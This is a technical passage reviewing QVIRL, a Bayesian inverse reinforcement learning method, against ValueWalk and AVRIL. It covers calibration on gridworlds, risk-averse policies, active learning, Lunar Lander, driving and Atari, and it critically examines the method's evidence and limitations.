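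Under the four equally likely candidates (1,0), (0,1), (1,1) and (2,1), the expert chooses a with probability 0.881, 0.119, 0.5 and 0.881 respectively. After one observed a, the exact posterior probability of (0,1) is 0.119/2.381 ≈ 0.05. QVIRL's objective, optimized over all probability distributions on the candidates, gives 0.12. The gap becomes more serious with more data. With Gaussian priors and 240 observed choices, 88% of them a, the exact posterior for r_A − r_B has a mean of about 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The best Gaussian under QVIRL's objective has a mean of about 1.45 and a standard deviation of 0.95. It gives a 6% probability that the expert prefers B, and further choices in the same proportions would hardly reduce that probability.

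Sampling Q-values during training would avoid the approximate formula. Bajgar and colleagues tried this in preliminary experiments, but training was slower and less stable, and the policies were worse. They did little tuning because each run took so long.

### Calibration on 100 gridworlds

The most thorough test used 100 random 8 × 8 grids. In each, a Boltzmann-rational expert with β = 2 gave five demonstrations of at most five steps. ValueWalk drew 5,000 samples to serve as a reference for the true posterior. Bajgar and colleagues gave AVRIL knowledge of the dynamics and tuned its penalty strength λ on ten other grids to match ValueWalk as closely as possible.

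| Measure | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from ValueWalk's reward distribution | 0 | 0.486 | 1.704 |
| Log density of the true reward | −2.432 | −2.437 | −7.568 |
| True rewards inside 90% intervals | 88.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
| Expert's action probabilities inside 90% intervals | 91.0% | 91.3% | 72.7% |
| Distance from ValueWalk's predicted policy | 0 | 0.207 | 0.250 |

AVRIL was badly overconfident, since barely half of the true rewards fell inside intervals that should have contained 90% of them. QVIRL's intervals had almost exactly the right coverage.

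This is weaker evidence for QVIRL than it appears. Bajgar and colleagues drew the true rewards from the same Gaussian that they used as the prior, so the prior's 90% intervals would contain about 90% of the true rewards even without demonstrations. The expert visited at most 25 of the 64 states, and the posterior for many of the others must have stayed close to the prior. If the 3 in their prior N(−1, 3) is a standard deviation, the prior would have an average log density of about −2.52, only slightly worse than ValueWalk's −2.43. The first row of the table is more informative because it measures how closely each method reproduces the reference distribution. In the last row, QVIRL's action predictions were only slightly closer to ValueWalk's than AVRIL's were.

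The test also used too few demonstrations to show whether QVIRL's uncertainty shrinks, as it should, when an expert makes many choices in the same state.

A smaller test on a 3 × 3 grid showed how sensitive AVRIL is to λ. With λ = 0.1, the posterior was practically the same as the prior. With λ = 0.2, the standard deviation fell below 0.2 in five of the nine states, where it should have been between 40 and 64, and with λ = 0.5 it was almost zero nearly everywhere. This fits the earlier calculation that AVRIL's variance is proportional to 1 − λ. The version with known dynamics applies its penalty to each of the five actions in a state. If the KL term counts each state only once, the factor becomes 1 − 5λ, which is zero at λ = 0.2.

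### Policies from the posterior

Bajgar and colleagues then used each posterior to choose two policies for the same 100 grids. One policy maximised the average return, and the other maximised the average return in the worst 10% of cases (CVaR). In the table, 0 is the return of a random policy and 100 is the best possible return under the true reward. The last two columns use rewards sampled by ValueWalk, some of which allow returns above 100.

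| Policy | True return | Average over the posterior | Worst 10% of the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, average | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, CVaR | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, average | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, CVaR | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL, average | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL, CVaR | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |
| Optimal for the true reward | 100 | 64.0 | −4.1 |

QVIRL's ordinary policy was almost as good as ValueWalk's, but its cautious policy, which plans for the worst cases, was less successful. Compared with the ordinary policy, it scored 16.8 points lower on average over the posterior and only 0.7 points higher in the worst cases, a gain well within the margin of error. ValueWalk's cautious policy scored 4.4 points lower on average and 2.2 points higher in the worst cases. Bajgar and colleagues suggest that QVIRL represents the unlikely extremes of the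 posterior less accurately than its mean.

The optimal policy for the true reward does badly in the worst cases because it crosses states that the expert never visited. An apprentice that has seen only the demonstrations cannot rule out that those states are dangerous.

In a simpler example, QVIRL's uncertainty led the apprentice to a sensible choice. Every cell in a small grid had a known reward except one, and the single demonstration went around that cell. An apprentice planning with the posterior mean would cut through it, because the shortcut's estimated value was 8.0 and the detour's was 5.2. When Bajgar and colleagues planned with the mean minus two standard deviations, the shortcut's value fell to 2.7 and the apprentice went around.

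### Lunar Lander, driving and active learning

On Lunar Lander and a simulated highway, QVIRL needed fewer demonstrations than AVRIL, IQ-Learn and behavioural cloning to reach the expert's level, and its results varied less from run to run. It also predicted held-out actions well after a single demonstration, while the other methods overfitted. The others caught up once they had 15 demonstrations on Lunar Lander and three on the highway. Each run took between 2 and 15 minutes on one processor core, so QVIRL is much closer to AVRIL's speed than to ValueWalk's.

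These environments are too large for a reference posterior. Better predictions of actions suggest a better posterior, but they do not test it directly.

QVIRL also had the advantage of being given the expert's exact β. In a separate gridworld experiment, Bajgar and colleagues gave it wrong values of β. Somewhat underestimating the expert's reliability did less harm than overestimating it, and even gave the best results when there were few demonstrations. They suggest inferring β along with the Q-values in future work.

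Active learning depends more directly on the uncertainty, because an observer with a misleading posterior will ask unhelpful questions. On the random grids, the observer could ask up to 30 questions, each time choosing a starting state and seeing five steps from it. When questions were chosen to maximise the expected information about the reward, QVIRL learned almost as fast as ValueWalk. AVRIL stopped improving after about ten questions, even when a planner was run for every reward sampled from its posterior.

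On Lunar Lander, the observer started with one demonstration and picked each new starting state from 100 candidates. Both information gain and ActiveVaR, which selects the state where the apprentice might lose most, did substantially better than random questions. No earlier method had used a Bayesian posterior without MCMC to choose questions in an environment like this.

### Atari games from pixels

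QVIRL is the first Bayesian IRL method to learn from raw images. Bajgar and colleagues followed IQ-Learn's test procedure on two Atari games, with 20 demonstrations each. The input was the last four frames, each 84 × 84 pixels. The table gives the average score and the log-likelihood of the expert's actions in five held-out demonstrations. Higher is better for both.

| Method | Pong, score | Pong, log-likelihood | Space Invaders, score | Space Invaders, log-likelihood |
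|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 19.1 | −14.81 | 597 | −18.67 |
| IQ-Learn | 20.0 | −12.43 | 740 | −8.99 |
| AVRIL | −5.2 | −8.79 | 658 | −18.62 |
| QVIRL | 19.7 | −2.09 | 701 | −5.19 |

QVIRL scored slightly below IQ-Learn in both games, but the differences are within the margin of error. Pong hardly distinguishes the methods, since behavioural cloning, which infers no reward, scored within a point of IQ-Learn.

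QVIRL's likelihoods were much better than the other methods', partly because it averages over uncertain Q-values and so avoids giving any action a probability near zero. They are still poor, though. Both games have six actions, so guessing uniformly would give an average log-likelihood of −1.79 per action. If the table's figures are also averages per action, QVIRL did worse than uniform guessing in both games.

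The prior also contained a good deal of human knowledge. It was a Gaussian process whose kernel compared image patches, movement between frames, overall layout and individual pixels. Bajgar and colleagues chose the weights of the four parts separately for each game, with patches and movement each making up 45% of the kernel for Pong. They also described by hand what each action does, such as moving left or firing. Training took about 90 minutes for Pong and seven hours for Space Invaders on a graphics processor.

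### Where the uncertainty is untrained

In ordinary Gaussian-process regression, the variance returns to its prior value far from the data. QVIRL's variance comes from a neural network and is not guaranteed to do this in states missing from the training data. Bajgar and colleagues point out that training shapes the posterior only where there are data, while uncertainty is most useful in states the expert did not visit. They therefore recommend adding recorded transitions from other sources, such as trial runs of the apprentice's current policy. Where such runs would be unsafe, as when treating hospital patients, the extra transitions would have to come from another source.

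With the additional data, the user again has to set a parameter. In continuous environments, QVIRL computes the KL term on small batches and weights it against the likelihood by a factor λ. This λ differs from AVRIL's, but it also affects how far the posterior can move from the prior. Bajgar and colleagues suggest that inducing points might remove the need for it, though covering a high-dimensional space would take many of them.

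All tests of QVIRL used a small, fixed set of actions. Both the likelihood and Clark's approximation go through the actions one by one, which is impossible if an action is a continuous quantity such as the force on a robot's joint. Dividing each joint's range into ten levels gives 100 actions for two joints but ten million for seven. The ValueWalk paper proposes sampling a limited number of actions instead, but leaves a method that works in many dimensions to future research.
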